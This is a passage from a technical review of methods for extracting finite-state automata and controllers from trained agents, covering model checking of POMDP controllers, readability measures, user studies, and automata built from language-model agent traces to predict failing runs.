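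The other method trains a second network, called a surrogate, to imitate the first using a fixed number of memory nodes. At each step the surrogate computes a score for every node, and these scores determine the probability of moving to each one. A random draw has no slope for training to follow, so during training the surrogate uses a smooth substitute called Gumbel-softmax:

y = softmax((p + g) / τ)

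Here p is the list of scores, g is random noise and τ is a temperature. When τ is high, y is spread over several nodes. Training gradually lowers τ, which brings y close to selecting a single node. Training also minimises the cross-entropy between the surrogate's predictions and the recorded actions.

The program writes out the controller by giving the trained surrogate every combination of memory node and observation and recording the probabilities of each action and each next node. The table therefore has no gaps, unlike the transition tables that Koul and colleagues built from recorded runs. But the surrogate extrapolates the entries for combinations that never came up in the recordings, rather than basing them on the agent's observed behaviour.

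Running a controller in a known environment produces a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make. Each of its states is a pair ⟨s, n⟩ of an environment state and a memory node. If o is the observation in s, the transition probabilities are

T(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) = η(n′ | n, o) · Σₐ α(a | n, o) p(s′ | s, a)

where α gives the controller's action probabilities and η its memory updates. The expected future reward V then satisfies one equation for each pair:

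V(⟨s, n⟩) = R(⟨s, n⟩) + Σ T(⟨s′, n′⟩ | ⟨s, n⟩) V(⟨s′, n′⟩)

R is the average immediate reward, and the sum runs over all next pairs. The model checker solves these equations to find V for the starting pair. An environment with 117,000 states and a three-node controller produces up to 351,000 equations. The original network's memory has too many possible states for this method, so Hudák and colleagues estimated the network's value from simulations.

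### Results on seven problems

The figures for the network and the two extracted controllers are averages over ten training runs, leaving out the highest and lowest quarters. The last three rows show the probability of reaching a goal and the others show expected reward, so higher is always better. All the surrogate controllers have three nodes. Saynt is a planner that builds a controller directly from the environment model. It is deterministic, so it ran once per problem. Its time limit was 30 minutes, about as long as Lexpop took.

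| Problem | Environment states | Original network (simulated) | Alergia controller | Surrogate controller | Saynt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.86 | 8.52 (20 nodes) | 8.54 | 8.59 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −48.17 | −51.49 (6 nodes) | −48.70 | −36.91 |
| network-3-8-20 | 17,000 | −7.36 | −8.07 (5 nodes) | −7.70 | −10.45 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −12.56 | −13.76 (11 nodes) | −12.71 | −16.12 |
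| intercept-16 | 130,000 | 1.00 | 0.98 (6 nodes) | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 (4 nodes) | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.61 | 0.58 (5 nodes) | 0.58 | 0.40 |

The surrogate controllers came within 5% of the network's value on every problem, and the Alergia controllers within 10%. Both beat Saynt on the five largest problems. Extra states don't guarantee a closer match. In network-5-10-8, the 11-node controller lost 1.20 points compared with the network, while the 3-node controller lost 0.15. The size of an Alergia controller depends mainly on the data and is hard to control. Checking one took up to six times as long as checking a surrogate controller.

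Hudák and colleagues describe these results as showing sufficient fidelity, but their tables compare values rather than actions. A controller could reach 0.84 in evade-n17 while choosing different actions from the network. The comparison also used two slightly different versions of the policy. In the simulations, the network sometimes chose unavailable actions, and the simulator replaced them with random ones. For extraction, they recorded a version that could choose only available actions, and this restriction slightly changed the policy's performance.

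The three nodes are also weak evidence of how much memory the original network uses, though they are better evidence of how little is enough to earn a similar reward. Hudák and colleagues gave the surrogate larger layers so that it could represent as much of the policy as possible without memory, and they randomly switched off parts of its recurrent layer in training to discourage overuse. This is a sensible way to get a small controller, but the surrogate may leave out some of the original agent's behaviour, because Wang and colleagues found that trained agents often respond to history they don't need.

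### When one controller has to work in many environments

Hudák and colleagues also tested families of environments that share states, observations and actions but differ in transitions or rewards. The families had between 140 and 12,000 members. A controller's score was its value in the member where it performed worst. A tool called PAYNT can find that member without testing each one separately. Lexpop added this member to the training set, trained the network further, extracted a new controller and repeated the process.

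Extraction is harder when the network's memory has to deal with uncertainty about the environment's rules as well as its hidden state. In a family of environments with moving obstacles, the extracted controllers did clearly worse than the network. The surrogate controllers averaged −86.86 in the worst case and the Alergia controllers −158.98, although the Alergia controllers had about twice as many nodes.

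Part of such a gap arises because the network's score was an average over the training environments, while the controller's was for the worst member of the whole family. On another family, avoid-large, the gap grew as the network improved. To help isolate the effect of memory there, Hudák and colleagues removed the layers that limited the surrogate to a few discrete nodes and let it carry a continuous memory vector instead. This version performed as well as the original network on the same training environments. The surrogate could therefore learn to perform well from the recordings, and the limit on its memory had lowered its reward.

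That experiment allowed at most ten nodes. The control removed the discrete memory altogether, so it doesn't show whether 20 nodes would have closed the gap or thousands would be needed.

### What a guarantee about the controller covers

Work on checking extracted controllers with a model checker began with *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019), in which researchers designed the controller's memory by hand. Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2020) instead extracted the memory from the network by quantised bottleneck insertion in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints*. Their networks learned by imitating a policy that could see the full state rather than by reinforcement learning.

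In one small example, three starting states look the same to the agent, which must reach a goal with a probability of at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always goes up succeeds only a third of the time. A two-node controller that alternates between up and down meets the requirement.

When a controller fails such a test, the model checker identifies critical pairs of memory node and environment state from which the requirement isn't met. The program measures how random the controller's choices are at these pairs. If the choices are close to uniform, the network probably hasn't learned what to do there, so the program trains it more on data that start from the critical states. If the choices are definite but wrong, the program allows the controller more memory. The always-up controller's choices are completely definite, so it gets a second node.

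In *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Carr, Jansen and Topcu (2021) extended the method to environments with about four million states. They also show how too little memory can change behaviour. In a task where a rover must work out which rocks are worth drilling, the best one-node controller drilled nothing and drove straight to the exit for a fixed reward. A model checker could calculate that controller's value exactly, but the controller would poorly describe a network that checks rocks and remembers the results.

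An exact check covers every situation the controller can reach in the modelled environment, however unlikely. If it shows that the controller collides with an obstacle in at most 1% of episodes, no further simulation is needed to confirm the figure. The guarantee depends on the environment model being correct. It also applies only to the controller, and Carr and colleagues state that "the guarantees do not directly carry over to the RNN-based policy".

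Extending the guarantee to the network would require a bound on how much its policy differs from the controller's after every history. Suppose that, after any history, the probabilities the two policies assign to any set of actions differ by at most ε. The probability of any event over T steps then differs by at most Tε. If ε = 0.001 and the controller is proven to have a collision rate of at most 1% over 100 steps, the network's rate is at most 11%. Average agreement on recorded steps can't establish this bound, because it must also hold for unrecorded histories.

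The alternative is to run the surrogate controller instead of the network, so that the guarantee covers the system in use. In network-5-10-8, this replacement lowered performance by an average of 0.15 points. It works well if the aim is a reliable policy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to understand a network that will stay in use.

### Histories that the agent seldom meets

Suppose the parcel shelf is empty in one episode out of 1,000. A log of 500 episodes then has a 61% chance of containing no empty shelf. In that case, an automaton for the robot on a timer would agree perfectly with the robot that watches for a parcel. A log with a 95% chance of including at least one empty shelf would have to be about 3,000 episodes long, and even then one episode of disagreement would barely change the average.

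Testing on strings has the same weakness. Weiss and colleagues compared random testing with their own search for counterexamples on two networks trained on balanced parentheses. The automata from random testing failed beyond two or three levels of nesting, yet agreed with their networks on 87% and 94% of the training strings. The automata from the search agreed on 99.98%. For the network trained on email addresses, random testing ran for 400 seconds and found no errors beyond an example supplied at the start, while the search found several within seconds.

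Choosing experiments rather than relying on random data can also make the automaton itself more accurate. In one of Muškardin's comparisons, a version of L* that chose its own traces and a version of Alergia that received random ones each learned a 35-state grid from about 390,000 traces. The average error in the probabilities of test events was 0.01 for L* and 0.67 for Alergia. The two did almost equally well on a model of a messaging protocol, so the benefit depends on how hard the important states are to reach by chance.

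The choice of test environments matters for the same reason. When Hudák and colleagues trained on randomly chosen members of a drone family, the network performed much better on those members than the extracted controllers did in the worst case. Training on the worst members found so far narrowed this gap.

When testing a policy, a search for disagreements has to produce situations that can really happen. The critical states found by Carr and colleagues are a useful place to start, although they show where the controller breaks a requirement, not where it differs from the network. Carr and colleagues suggest starting reinforcement-learning episodes from these states to give the agent more practice there. To test fidelity, a program could replay a history that leads to a critical state, so that the network's memory is realistic, and then compare the network's actions with the controller's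 from there.

Interventions can test the automaton's states more directly. If two histories lead to the same state, the agent should respond in the same way to whatever follows. An experimenter can replay each history, present the same new events (such as an empty shelf or a blocked corridor) after both, and compare the agent's action probabilities. A consistent difference shows that the automaton has merged histories that the agent treats differently. If two histories lead to different states, the agent's behaviour should differ after at least one possible continuation. Failing to find one after a thorough search suggests that the extra state came from the extraction method or the data, though a longer continuation could still reveal a difference.

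## How do the number of states and the horizon limit readability?

A perfectly accurate automaton can be too large to read, because some tasks need many states and a longer horizon can add more. However, the number of states is a poor measure of readability, because an automaton with a thousand states may follow one simple rule, and one with only three may include a table with hundreds of thousands of entries.

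### How state counts grow

The test on pairs of histories gives a lower limit on the number of states. If each pair in a set of N histories has a continuation that separates it, any automaton for the task needs at least N states.

If the parcel robot earns a bonus only for its Tth delivery, the histories with 0, 1, …, T deliveries need T + 1 separate states. Any two of them, with i and j deliveries where i < j, must be kept apart because the same future deliveries can earn different rewards. After T − i more deliveries, the first history reaches its Tth delivery and earns the bonus, while the second is already past its Tth and earns nothing for that delivery. If every Tth delivery earned a bonus, T states would be enough, because the count could restart after each bonus.

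Now suppose the robot has to deliver n different parcels in any order and earns its reward when it delivers the last one. The automaton needs a state for every possible set of parcels already delivered, so it needs 2ⁿ states. Any two incomplete sets need separate states because one contains a parcel that the other lacks. If the robot delivers everything missing from the set with that parcel, it completes that set and earns the reward. The same deliveries earn nothing if it started with the other set, because that parcel is still missing. The complete set also needs its own state because no further delivery earns a reward. Ten parcels therefore require 1,024 states, compared with 11 if the order is fixed.

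Remembering recent events can take even more states. Suppose that a lamp shows one of m colours at each step, and the robot must press the button for the colour it saw k steps earlier. The automaton has to store the last k colours in order. It needs a separate state for each of the mᵏ possible sequences, because any two of them will require different buttons at some later step. With four colours and a delay of five steps, it needs 4⁵ = 1,024 states.

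| Size | Counting to this number | This many subgoals in any order | This many recent symbols, out of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |

All three tasks are still easy to explain. The robot keeps a tally, ticks off a checklist or remembers the last few colours. The diagrams become unreadable because they contain a separate state for every possible value of the tally, checklist or list of colours.

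### What a longer horizon changes

A longer horizon doesn't always require more memory. The parcel robot's two states are enough for a corridor of five cells or 500, because "carrying" can last for any number of steps. The number of states grows if the agent has to know how long ago something happened, or if it keeps learning facts that it will need later.

A belief is a probability distribution over the hidden states of the environment, given the history so far. Hudák and colleagues point out that the number of possible beliefs grows exponentially with the horizon, so a policy that responds to small differences between beliefs may need a very large automaton.

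A long episode can also add states to the diagram without making the behaviour harder to understand. The robot on a timer has eight states in a corridor of five cells and would have 100 in a corridor of 51. Danesh and colleagues' method would draw either chain of states as a single arc.

Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) describe a similar case in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*. A robot on a 6×6 grid starts in one of four cells and senses only whether it has hit an obstacle or reached the exit. It goes one step south, three west and three south, then east until it reaches the exit. Its controller has seven memory nodes, mainly because it has to count steps.

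Third, each history appears less often in the data as histories get longer. If two symbols are equally likely at every step, there are 2ᵀ possible histories of length T. A million episodes contain about 977 examples of each ten-step history, but only about one of each 20-step history. In the earlier example, Alergia needed 185 visits to each node, which a million episodes provide for histories of up to 12 steps but not for 13.

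Merging nodes near the root pools their examples and lets the algorithm compare longer histories, but those comparisons are only as reliable as the earlier merges. A small automaton for a long task may therefore mean that the data were too sparse to reveal a difference, not that the agent needs little memory.

### Three nodes can hide 474,000 entries

One of Hudák and colleagues' controllers has three memory nodes and about 158,000 possible observations. Its action and next node depend on both the current node and the observation, so its full table has about 474,000 entries. Each entry gives probabilities for up to seven actions and three next nodes, which brings the table to about 4.7 million numbers. Their three-node controller for a small maze has only 22 observations and therefore 66 entries, although a diagram of its nodes and arrows could look the same as the larger controller's.

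Azeem and colleagues point out that each circle in such a drawing stands for a whole table of actions, and each arrow may stand for so many observations that a reader can't tell why the controller changes state. The arrows are usually the larger problem. In many of their controllers, the next node depends on both the current and next observations, so the transition table must cover pairs of observations. One controller with nine nodes had 447 rows for actions but 121,837 for transitions.

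Several measures of readability are possible, and each misses something.

| Measure | What it indicates | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | how many classes of histories the automaton separates | the rules inside each state |
| Number of transitions | how much a reader would have to check in full | patterns, such as a long chain that one sentence can describe |
| Number of decision points | how often the next state depends on the observation | how complicated each decision is |
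| Meaning of the labels | whether a reader can apply the diagram to a new situation | nothing that a program can count, so it needs a test with people |

The number of states can't settle the matter, because Danesh and colleagues' three-state Acrobot machine was harder to follow than the one with four.

### Hierarchies and conditions

A hierarchy lets one automaton call another, as a computer program calls a subroutine. If a robot carries out the same eight-step routine on each of five floors, a flat automaton needs 40 states, while a hierarchy needs 13, five for the floors and eight for the shared routine. This works only if the routine is the same on every floor. If the robot behaves slightly differently on the third floor, the hierarchy must either include a second version of the routine or leave out the difference.

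Automata can also run side by side. For the ten parcels, ten two-state automata can each record whether the robot has delivered one parcel, which takes 20 states instead of 1,024, but no single diagram then shows how the parcels interact. If the robot takes a different route with the blue parcel while the red one is missing, someone who reads only the blue parcel's automaton won't see why.

There is little evidence that nesting smaller state machines inside states makes diagrams easier to read. Software engineers have tested this in controlled experiments with statecharts, a type of diagram that allows such nesting. One series of studies found no clear benefit. Another found that nesting helped, but couldn't determine how many levels were best.

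A symbolic condition replaces a long list of symbols on an arrow with a formula. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes an office building using six true-or-false facts, such as whether the robot is in the first office. Each combination of these facts is a symbol, so there are 2⁶ = 64. The condition "in the first office" covers 32 of them. An automaton that checks whether the robot keeps visiting both offices has three states, so its full transition table has 3 × 64 = 192 entries, but a few short conditions can replace them.

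As with Krug and Neider's formulas, the facts must be meaningful to the reader. The reader must also work out correctly what each combination of "and", "or" and "not" allows.

### Decision trees inside the states

Azeem and colleagues keep a controller's memory nodes but replace its tables with decision trees. Each node gets one tree for choosing an action and another for choosing the next node. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the observation. The algorithm picks the test that best separates the outputs in the tables, then repeats this for each branch until every leaf has only one output. The trees reproduce the tables exactly, so the controller's behaviour doesn't change.

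A mouse looking for cheese in a maze is an example in both the 2024 paper and Azeem and colleagues' shorter 2026 version. The mouse senses only the walls around it, so several cells look the same. In the first memory node, it goes up the side corridors and left along the top one. When it reaches the top left corner or the middle of the top corridor, it switches to the second node, in which it goes rightward to the middle and then down to the cheese. None of the trees tests whether the mouse can go up, so a reader can predict the mouse's behaviour without knowing this. But this doesn't show that a neural network trained on the same maze wouldn't use that fact, because other wall readings can provide the same information.

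The method reduced transition tables by an average factor of 13.5 on one set of problems and 5.54 on another. The action tables shrank by a factor of only about 1.7 on both. The next table shows how much the results varied.

| Problem | Memory nodes | Rows in transition table | Nodes in transition trees | Tree nodes with skips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid | 9 | 121,837 | 1,381 | 945 |
| evade | 31 | 296,100 | 14,003 | 8,607 |
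| intercept, version 1 | 5 | 176,714 | 19,551 | 11,549 |
| intercept, version 2 | 5 | 189,017 | 11,421 | 14,157 |
| obstacle | 7 | 24 | 9 | 9 |

The first intercept controller has far fewer memory nodes than the evade controller, but its trees are larger. Even the avoid controller's 945 tree nodes are too many for most people to read through.

The last column adds another shortcut, called skips, for controllers that a planner builds one memory node at a time. Each new node can switch directly to any earlier one, so the trees for a ten-node controller may need up to 45 labels for the next node. With skips, the controller moves back one node at a time, without acting, until it reaches the right one, so the trees need only 18 labels. Skips usually make the trees smaller, although those for the second intercept controller grew. However, a reader may have to follow up to nine skips to find a single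 action.

Small trees don't explain a policy by themselves. Azeem and colleagues give another example, in which a rover has to cross a grid without running out of fuel. They could read from the trees that the rover goes south, then east, then north until it meets a wall, then west until it meets another. But they had to work out for themselves that it was circling, which lets it either return to refuel or reach the next fuel station. They conclude that the trees are a first step towards an explanation.

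Randomness can also make a policy harder to read. In a model of heart disease treatment, the first tree was easy to follow and recommended invasive procedures only after a positive stress test. Later trees chose randomly between treatments, and Azeem and colleagues found these harder to interpret.

Trees can be smaller if they don't have to be exact. Azeem and colleagues suggest ignoring the lowest levels, which often cover special cases. *dtControl2+ε* (2026) trades optimality for explainability, but its method applies to Markov decision processes, where a good policy doesn't need memory.

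### Size penalties and partial views

A size penalty makes an algorithm choose a simpler description when a larger one is only slightly more accurate. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) uses one to draw policy graphs, a kind of graph introduced earlier in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019). Each arrow in these graphs shows where an action leads. Each node is a group of similar environment states, so it describes the agent's current situation, not its memory.

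CAPS chooses the grouping that minimises the sum of three terms: an error in the estimated future reward, the average uncertainty about the agent's action within a group, and α times the number of groups. If α is 0.01, going from 20 groups to 10 lowers the sum as long as the other two terms together rise by less than 0.1. As with AutRL's penalties, the user's choice of α partly determines the size of the result. Penalties can also remove rare behaviour, as when Parac and colleagues' learner left out one of two ways to succeed.

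Partial views keep the full record but show only the part that answers a question. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets people search video clips of an agent by choosing conditions from menus. For example, they can ask for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The program turns the request into an automaton and returns the clips that the automaton accepts. This automaton represents the user's question, not the agent. The menus for the driving task allow 30,000 questions, but users still have to work out which one to ask.

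### What user studies have found

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* calls one kind of state-machine policy easy to interpret and modify. But no published study appears to have tested whether people predict or correct an agent better with an automaton that represents its memory than with another explanation. The closest evidence comes from studies of policy graphs, logical rules and decision trees.

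McCalmon and colleagues recruited 120 online workers to study an agent in Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed in a valley to climb out. Each worker saw a picture of the car and either one of three policy graphs or no graph. Those with a graph were asked to identify the node that matched the picture, and the researchers then told them the correct one. Finally, all the workers were asked to predict the agent's next action.

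| Explanation | Correct node | Correct action | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | – | 3% | – |
| Topin and Veloso's graph | 3% | 28% | 3% |
| A graph from another earlier method | 42% | 47% | 16% |
| CAPS graph | 78% | 87% | 70% |

Of the three graphs, only the CAPS graph described each node in words, such as "high up on the left slope". The result is good evidence that meaningful labels help, but it doesn't show how much the structure of the graph helped. The larger difference in the paper's abstract, 80% against 10%, comes from the 20 workers in each group who took longest to answer. Mountain Car doesn't require memory either, because the car's position and speed are enough to choose an action.

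*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) compared two ways to summarize what a team of agents does. One used a separate graph for each agent to show the sequences of tasks it had completed. The other showed which tasks had to come before others across the whole team. Each of the 20 participants used both summaries. On average, they answered 4.25 out of 6 questions correctly with the team summary and 3.1 with the separate graphs.

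The separate graphs are the closest of these explanations to an automaton that records history, and they did worse. However, the questions were about how agents worked together, which separate graphs don't show directly. Participants also saw the team summary as a table and a list of rules, not as a diagram. In the largest search-and-rescue test, the team diagram had 8 nodes and the separate graphs had 534. But each team diagram covered only one episode, and the 100 episodes covered by the graphs produced 100 different team diagrams.

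Logical conditions may be harder to use than they look. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) showed 62 people rules for a robot playing capture the flag and asked whether every plan that followed the rules would win. On average, participants chose the correct answer out of three 45% of the time. They were especially likely to approve rules that could lead to a loss, and were almost as confident when wrong as when right.

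Neither the format of the rules (formulas, indented English or decision trees) nor their complexity made a significant difference. Readers of an automaton might do better, because checking whether one condition on an arrow is true is easier than judging every possible plan. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal logic was interpretable, and found that none had tested this claim on people other than the authors.

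In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), people found it easier to work out what a decision tree would do than what a neural network would do, and they checked the tree faster. *ReShap* (2026) asked 50 people to predict the actions of a decision tree playing Ms Pac-Man, but didn't compare the tree with any other explanation. Amitai and colleagues found that people with some knowledge of AI were better at finding faults in an agent when they could search its clips than when they saw a fixed selection.

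None of these studies tested whether people understood an agent's memory. A direct test could show participants two histories of the parcel robot that end in the same cell, one with a parcel and one without, and ask what the robot will do next. Some participants would get the automaton, and others a decision tree or recorded clips. Researchers could also add a fault to one transition and ask participants to find and repair it. Repeating the test with automata of 2, 20 and 200 states would show where readability begins to fail, which no one has measured.

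## Does the method work on language-model agents?

In a language-model agent, a language model chooses each step, such as searching a file, calling a tool or replying to a customer. Researchers have recently begun to extract automata from recordings of such agents. These automata are small and quick to build, and they show which kinds of step tend to follow which. They show less about how behaviour depends on history, because the largest study used a construction that keeps only the last step. All of these studies examine finished agents in use or under test, so none covers a reinforcement-learning run.

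### Text, chance and a memory that the agent can reread

The trajectory of a language-model agent is a long exchange of messages, commands and replies. Hardly any message occurs twice, so the labelling function has to discard almost all of the text. In one set of recordings from a coding agent, it grouped 175 different commands into seven categories, so an edit that fixes a bug gets the same symbol as an edit that introduces one.

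The policy is also random, because the model samples its words. The traces therefore contain only positive examples, and Gold proved that no learner can always succeed from positive examples alone.

Memory differs most. The agent rereads the conversation before each step, so a detail from the first message can affect the fiftieth action without passing through a small internal state. Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, classify agents by what they can store between steps:

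- If storage has a fixed limit, a finite automaton can describe the set of possible traces. An example is a flight-booking agent that fills in a destination, a date and a budget from fixed lists.
- If the agent can also pause a task, start a subtask and return, to any depth, it needs a stack, and its traces form a context-free language.
- If the agent can write notes without limit and reread any of them, it can imitate any computer program. No general method can then decide whether it will ever reach an unsafe state.

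If an agent has only its context window, the text the model can read at once, its memory has a fixed limit. But a window of 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow about 10^640,000 possible contexts, and the theorem doesn't identify which differences between them a readable automaton can safely ignore. The theorem also covers only which traces are possible, not how likely they are. A language model gives some probability to almost any step the software permits, so the set of possible traces reveals little about what the agent usually does.

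### One state for each activity

The largest study, *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), used twelve public datasets of agents that write code, browse websites, operate computers and serve customers. Each message becomes a symbol, which the paper calls an activity. For a tool call, this is usually the tool's name, and for other messages it is the sender and message type. The alphabets have 6 to 42 symbols.

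The program builds a prefix tree and merges all nodes reached by the same activity. Unlike RPNI and Alergia, it does not compare the nodes' continuations. It then deletes any transition that occurred only once in the dataset, unless that transition is the only way out of its state. This takes milliseconds and gives one state per activity plus a start state, so the machines have 7 to 43 states.

The number of states is therefore the size of the alphabet plus one, regardless of how much memory the agent uses. For the parcel robot, with the symbols n, p and o, this construction gives four states, twice as many as the robot needs. Yet in the middle of the corridor the last symbol is n whether or not the robot has a parcel, so the four-state machine can't predict whether the robot will go left or right.

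An earlier abstract of *Automata from Agent Traces* called the machine "provably minimal", but the latest version says only that it is compact. The weaker wording is right because a minimal machine would merge states that allow the same continuations. If two lookup tools are always followed by a tool's reply, for example, it would merge their states.

The deleted transitions matter for auditing, because something an agent did once in thousands of runs may be meaningless, but it may also be what an auditor most wants to see.

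### What replay fitness measures

Cho and colleagues test the machines by calculating replay fitness, the share of a trace's steps for which the machine has a transition, averaged over all traces. Replay fitness was at least 0.997 for every dataset on runs they had not used to build the machines.

This test is weaker than fidelity because the machine only has to permit what the agent did, not predict it. A one-state machine that permits everything scores 1.000, and EDSM, which had no negative examples, produced that machine on these datasets.

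A useful machine must also reject sequences that the agent wouldn't produce. The machines rejected all random traces and at least 99.9% of real traces with their steps shuffled. But a long shuffled trace is easy to reject, because one forbidden pair of neighbouring steps is enough. Traces from one of the coding agents averaged 87 steps. A machine that allowed 90% of all pairs would still accept only about one in 8,600 random traces of that length.

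Smaller changes are harder to detect. When the researchers deleted one step from each trace, the machines rejected between 61% and 98% of the altered traces, depending on the dataset. The machines accept any sequence made entirely of familiar pairs of steps, even if the sequence as a whole is strange.

### How much the last activity leaves out

The prediction results measure what this construction loses. Cho and colleagues measured cross-entropy, the predictive loss defined earlier, in bits. Over five datasets, always predicting from the overall frequency of each activity gave a loss of 2.44 bits per step. The machine reduced this to 0.93. The best predictor on average, a logistic regression that used the machine's state and up to seven recent activities, reached 0.73.

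| Dataset | Machine | Longer context |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith (coding) | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| SWE-agent (coding) | 1.07 | 0.69 |
| Who&When (teams of agents) | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| ATBench (safety tests) | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| Average, including Mind2Web (web tasks) | 0.93 | 0.73 |

On a typical step, the machine assigned a probability of about 52% to the activity that came next, and the longer-context predictor assigned about 60%. The 0.20-bit difference is a lower limit on the information that earlier steps add, since a better predictor might gain more from them. Even the longer-context predictor received only activity labels, not the text that the agent reads.

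The researchers report that the machine's predictions match those of a bigram model, which uses only the previous symbol, to within 0.0009 bits on all twelve datasets. Traces with the same activities in a different order end in distinct states only if their last activities differ, although the researchers omit this condition when they make the claim elsewhere.

Averages also understate the problem, because some steps are trivial to predict. In the SWE-agent recordings, replies to the agent's commands appear as messages from the user, and one symbol for such messages makes up 49.9% of all steps. The machine predicts these steps easily because a reply almost always follows a command. When the agent has to choose its next command, the machine is nearly always in the same state, whether the agent has just searched, edited or run a test. Its forecast of the agent's choice is therefore little more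 than the overall frequency of each command.

If the replies are perfectly predictable, all the loss comes from the commands, which make up the other half of the steps. The machine's loss would then be about 2.1 bits per command, compared with 1.4 for the longer-context predictor.

Cho and colleagues also estimated how uncertain the next activity is when the last one, two or three activities are known. For SWE-agent, the uncertainty was 1.06, 0.80 and 0.79 bits respectively. They conclude that the previous action mostly determines what the agent does. The small drop from two activities to three isn't strong evidence for this, because the third activity back is usually another reply. Comparing two activities with four would be a fairer test, because the fourth is usually an earlier command.

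The missing history can also create false alarms. Suppose a customer-service agent must check a customer's identity before giving a refund. It always does so, but the customer sends more messages between the check and the refund. The machine's state just before the refund is "message from the customer", which is also its state at the start of the conversation. The diagram therefore contains a path from the first message to a refund with no identity check, although no run ever followed that path.

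*PrefixGuard* (2026) deals with this kind of risk by going back to the recorded traces. It learns its symbols from them and builds a small automaton with a risk level for each state. Its evaluation used a model checker to test five rules for a retail agent's tool use, then compared the violations with the original traces.

### Predicting which runs will fail

Cho and colleagues also used their machines to predict which runs would fail. For each run, they calculated how often it visited each state, the length of the messages and number of errors in each state, and how surprising the transitions were. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to separate failed runs from successful ones. They report its AUROC, which is the probability that it gives a random failed run a higher risk than a random successful one. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

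The best score was 0.94, for customer service at a telephone company. The other seven sets of real recordings scored between 0.77 and 0.90, and one synthetic set scored 0.70. Replay fitness alone scored about 0.5, so failed runs fit the machine about as well as successful ones.

Most of this success doesn't depend on the automaton. In a separate comparison on the telephone data, a neural network scored 0.962 using only the count of each activity, the length of the run and the variety of its activities. The same kind of network scored 0.969 with features from the automaton. For SWE-agent, statistics of the activity sequence scored 0.793 and the automaton's features scored 0.813. Those features also include message lengths and error rates, which the sequence statistics lack, so even this small gain may not come from the automaton's states.

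The machine makes the predictions easier to interpret. In the SWE-smith data, for example, the error rate at the editing step was 31% in failed runs and 12% in successful ones. A developer can use this difference to decide to inspect the editing step, but it doesn't show whether the errors caused the failures.

A simple monitor based on the machine stopped SWE-agent runs after an average of 32% of their steps. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of the runs it stopped would have failed. The high failure rate across all runs, 84.3%, makes these results look better than they are. By these figures, the monitor would also have stopped about 84% of the runs that succeeded. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that flagging every run gives a slightly higher F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

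### Do the tools or the model shape behaviour?

Cho and colleagues suggest that the structure of an agent's behaviour depends more on the surrounding software than on the language model. Their evidence comes from tau2-bench, a benchmark on which four models (GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) did the same airline, retail and telephone tasks with the same tools.

A machine built from all four models' traces replays each model's traces with a fitness of 1.000. This result was nearly certain in advance because the combined machine contains every transition that any of the models used more than once. It would replay all four sets of traces even if the models' behaviour had little in common.

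Machines built from one model at a time are better evidence that the models tend to put the same kinds of step next to each other. These machines have almost the same states and share 80% to 92% of their transitions. When a machine built from one model replayed another model's traces, average fitness was 0.962 for the airline tasks, 0.972 for retail and 0.990 for telephone service.

Some of that overlap comes from the format of the conversation, since a tool's reply follows a tool call whichever model made the call. Agents can also share a transition but use it at different rates. An agent that checks an order before 99% of refunds can have the same diagram as one that checks before half of them.

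On the same benchmark, machines built separately from successful and failed runs had identical structures, so the diagrams did not show what distinguished success from failure. Differences between models also affected the classifiers. When they were trained on one model and used to predict failures for another, their average AUROC fell from 0.877 to 0.786, and for one pair of models on the airline tasks it was only 0.56.

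The evidence supports only the claim that the tools and the message format largely determine which steps can follow which. To show that they matter more than the model, researchers would have to run the same models on the same tasks with different tools, and compare the effect of changing the tools with the effect of changing the model.

### Separate states for the same last step

*ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) uses a construction that can keep more history. A language model reads the recorded runs, proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the results, and merges categories that mean the same thing. It then labels every step with one action category and one result category. The Alergia algorithm turns the labelled runs into a Markov chain, in which each state is labelled with one of these pairs and each transition has a probability.

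Alergia compares what happens after each state, so two states can have the same label. If an agent usually succeeds after a search early in a run but gets stuck after the same kind of search later, the chain can have a separate "search" state for each case, whereas a machine with one state per activity can't distinguish them.

The case study used an agent that tests computer security by trying to gain full control of deliberately vulnerable machines. The agent ran 20 times in each of 12 scenarios, with up to 20 steps per run. In one of the simplest scenarios, the chain showed that after finding the weakness, the agent used it immediately in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the other 70%. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues say they don't know exactly why it explored further. All the observed paths in this scenario ended in success, but even 20 successes in 20 runs would be compatible with a failure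 rate of up to about 14%.

Each chain is learned from at most 400 steps (20 runs of 20 steps), so a chain with 57 states averages about seven visits per state. Alergia needs far more than that to detect moderate differences in what follows each state. It is also unclear how much history the 57 states record. States with different labels can't merge, so many categories would produce a large chain even if no two states shared a label. The paper doesn't report how many states share one.

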